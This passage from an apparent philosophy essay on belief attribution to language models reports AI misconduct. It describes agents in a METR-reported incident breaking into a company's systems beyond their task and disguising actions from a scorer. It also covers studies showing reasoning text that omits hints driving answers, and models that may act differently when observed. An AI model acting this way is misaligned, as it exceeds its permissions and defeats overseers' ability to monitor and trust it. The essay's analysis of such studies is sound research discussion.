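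Friedman and Duede also think we can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from their behaviour, without settling whether they have mental states. This is plausible when deciding whether to give a model access to a certain tool, but less so if the model might behave differently when its outputs suggest it is under observation, a possibility they raise themselves. Behaviour also doesn't always reveal the mechanism. Clock and Pizza networks give the same answer to every sum, and researchers told them apart by examining the scores behind the answers and removing parts of the networks. So behaviour may be the right place to start, but even the fish example ends with the discovery of a mechanism.

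### Does a mechanism make beliefs redundant?

People who dismiss talk of beliefs in language models often say that a model is just multiplying matrices or just predicting the next word. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls the reasoning behind this the architectural redundancy argument. According to this argument, descriptions in mental terms are unnecessary because we have a complete description of the algorithm.

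The paper replies with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. For example, people monitor whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold. They do so by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and these signals travel along certain nerves to certain parts of the brain. None of these three descriptions makes the others unnecessary. If a complete account at a lower level excluded mental descriptions, a complete neuroscience would show that people have no use for the word "belief" either.

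This reply defeats the quick version of the argument, but it doesn't show that beliefs belong in an account of language models. Marr's scheme contains no psychological level, as the paper acknowledges, and being able to describe a system at several levels doesn't establish which descriptions are worth having. "It adds modulo 113" was worth having because it predicted the network's answers to sums it had not been trained on, and belief explanations should have to pass the same sort of test.

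Chalmers gives three reasons to think an account that uses only algorithms would be worse, even if it predicted everything. It might be too hard for people to understand, it would not explain *why* the system acted, and it might miss generalisations. The first concern is reasonable, but it concerns human limits rather than the system. The second seems to beg the question, because a causal account does explain why something happened, unless we have already decided that only a reason counts. The third is the most serious, and the similarity between the 700 runs is a good candidate for a generalisation that such an account might miss. Chalmers concedes that an algorithmic account will often predict better, and claims only that explanations in terms of attitudes have some advantages it lacks.

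*Three frameworks for AI mentality* takes a different redundancy argument more seriously. Models produce sentences about their own thoughts and feelings because they learn from human writing, which contains such sentences. This explains the sentences, so they are poor evidence that the model has the states they mention. The two explanations compete here because both concern what caused the sentences. When Anthropic had an instance of Claude run a small shop in its offices as an experiment, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as a sincere intention would have made a very bad prediction. By contrast, agents in the Hugging Face incident who wrote that they would join in then did so.

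The paper also observes that the mechanism matters more for some mental words than for others. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can do tasks that others solve by rotating an image in their heads. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. So when we say that someone uses imagery, we are making a claim about how they do the task. The paper suggests that "belief" implies less about mechanism. If so, discovering that a model works by an alien mechanism would not show that it has no beliefs. But some philosophers think that having a belief requires a specific inner structure. On their view, a mechanistic account could show that a model has no beliefs, but only by showing that it lacks this structure, not just by being complete.

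### Reasons given and causes at work

Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits added 36 and 59 by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit, but the model's explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped cause it. It is what people usually write when asked how they did a sum.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because later tokens depend on it. If *q* is the question, *c* the written reasoning and *a* the answer, then

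P(a | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) P(a | q, c).

The question can affect the answer by changing the reasoning or directly, through the *q* in the last term. In an extreme case, P(a | q, c) would be the same for every *c*, and even a sensible argument would make no difference to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that tested how far this is true of Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the text probably did little to produce it. If inserted mistakes change the answer, the text was one of the causes, though there may have been other causes that don't appear in it.

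Researchers look for such unmentioned causes by adding a hint to a question, for instance that the user favours a certain option. They compare the model's answers with and without the hint to see whether the hint made the difference. When the model follows the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

A 2025 Anthropic study tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in this way. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the share of faithful reasoning was as low as 25% for some types of hint. A follow-up by Young tested 12 open-weight models with six types of hint and found keywords related to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

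Someone who reads only a model's answers would therefore miss most of the influences planted in these experiments. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* hypothesizes that when a model follows a misleading hint and mentions it in only one place, that place is almost always the reasoning rather than the answer.

The difference between 25% and 87.5% doesn't show that newer models report their reasons more faithfully, because the studies used different models and the presence of a keyword is a weak standard. A text that mentions the hint and then claims to ignore it would count as acknowledging it, even if the hint decided the answer. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but that study tested only hints that invite a model to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also reports evidence that faithfulness varies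 with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model may have no single rate of faithfulness.

In the Hugging Face case, METR had the agents' reasoning text as well as their final answers, which helps. The hint experiments mostly show that something can drive an answer without appearing in the text. The reasons that do appear can still have an effect, so the agents' interest in the scorer may have been a real cause, alongside others that went unmentioned. We should least expect to find habits from training in the text. For example, METR noticed that agents took trouble to disguise their actions from the scorer but didn't disguise their reasoning, and suggests that they may have learned in training that scorers don't look at reasoning. If so, the habit could have shaped everything they wrote without any of them writing about it.

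### Norms of coherence

Explaining what an agent does by its beliefs works only if its beliefs, desires and actions fit together to some extent. Chalmers thinks that having beliefs and desires plausibly consists partly in doing what one believes will bring about what one wants. If an agent's actions bore no relation to its supposed goals, we would conclude that we had the goals wrong. So coherence looks like a standard we apply to the system rather than something we find in it.

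We can test whether we need the standard with a simple rule of probability. The chances someone gives to a statement *p* and to its negation should add up to 1. For a model, we can measure

r = P(p) + P(not p) − 1

over thousands of statements. If *r* is usually close to 0, we can predict the model's answer about "not *p*" from its answer about *p*. For this we only need the regularity. The norm says that *r* ought to be 0 even where it isn't, and this adds nothing to the prediction. It might seem to predict that the model will correct itself when someone points out the inconsistency. But whether models do this is something we would also have to find out by trying.

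Relying on the norm can even make an interpreter's predictions worse. During the incident, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the break-in. If we assumed that the agents had a coherent set of values, we would not expect them to refuse to send a polite email while breaking into a company's systems. Models may have learned to refuse requests that resemble well-known examples of manipulation, and this break-in may have resembled those examples less. This is a guess about regularities, and researchers could test it by rephrasing the proposal.

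We could try to preserve coherence by dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments, each internally consistent and active only in some contexts. Friedman and Duede mention this as a further possibility that would be hard to detect with probes. People do seem to have fragmented beliefs. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't work out what this would imply about the rest of their lives. However, if we allow a new fragment for every context, any system will count as coherent and we can no longer predict anything, just as unlimited mappings let us find any algorithm in a network. For fragments to be useful, we have to specify in advance which contexts share one, and that is again a claim about regularities.

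The same goes for reasons. One agent argued for carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is a poor justification, and the agent had just noted in the same text that the break-in was outside the scope of the task. But METR can use the reason in an explanation without thinking it a good one. It is enough that text like this tended to come before further attempts, and that notes about the limits of the task seldom came before stopping. We need a norm to say that the agent should have stopped, but that is a separate question from why it didn't.

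Some philosophers would reply that we attribute beliefs and intentions to people partly to hold them to certain ways of acting, a view that Friedman and Duede discuss under the name "mindshaping". Someone who accepts that she has promised to come has a reason to turn up, and other people will complain if she doesn't, so saying that she intends to come helps to make it true. Developers may do something similar when they reward a model for keeping to what it has stated, much as ratings for truthfulness can, on some views, make truth a standard for a model's states. In that case, we would have to mention a norm of coherence to explain why the model is coherent, because people applied that norm when they trained it. We could still explain a particular action by the weights that this training produced.
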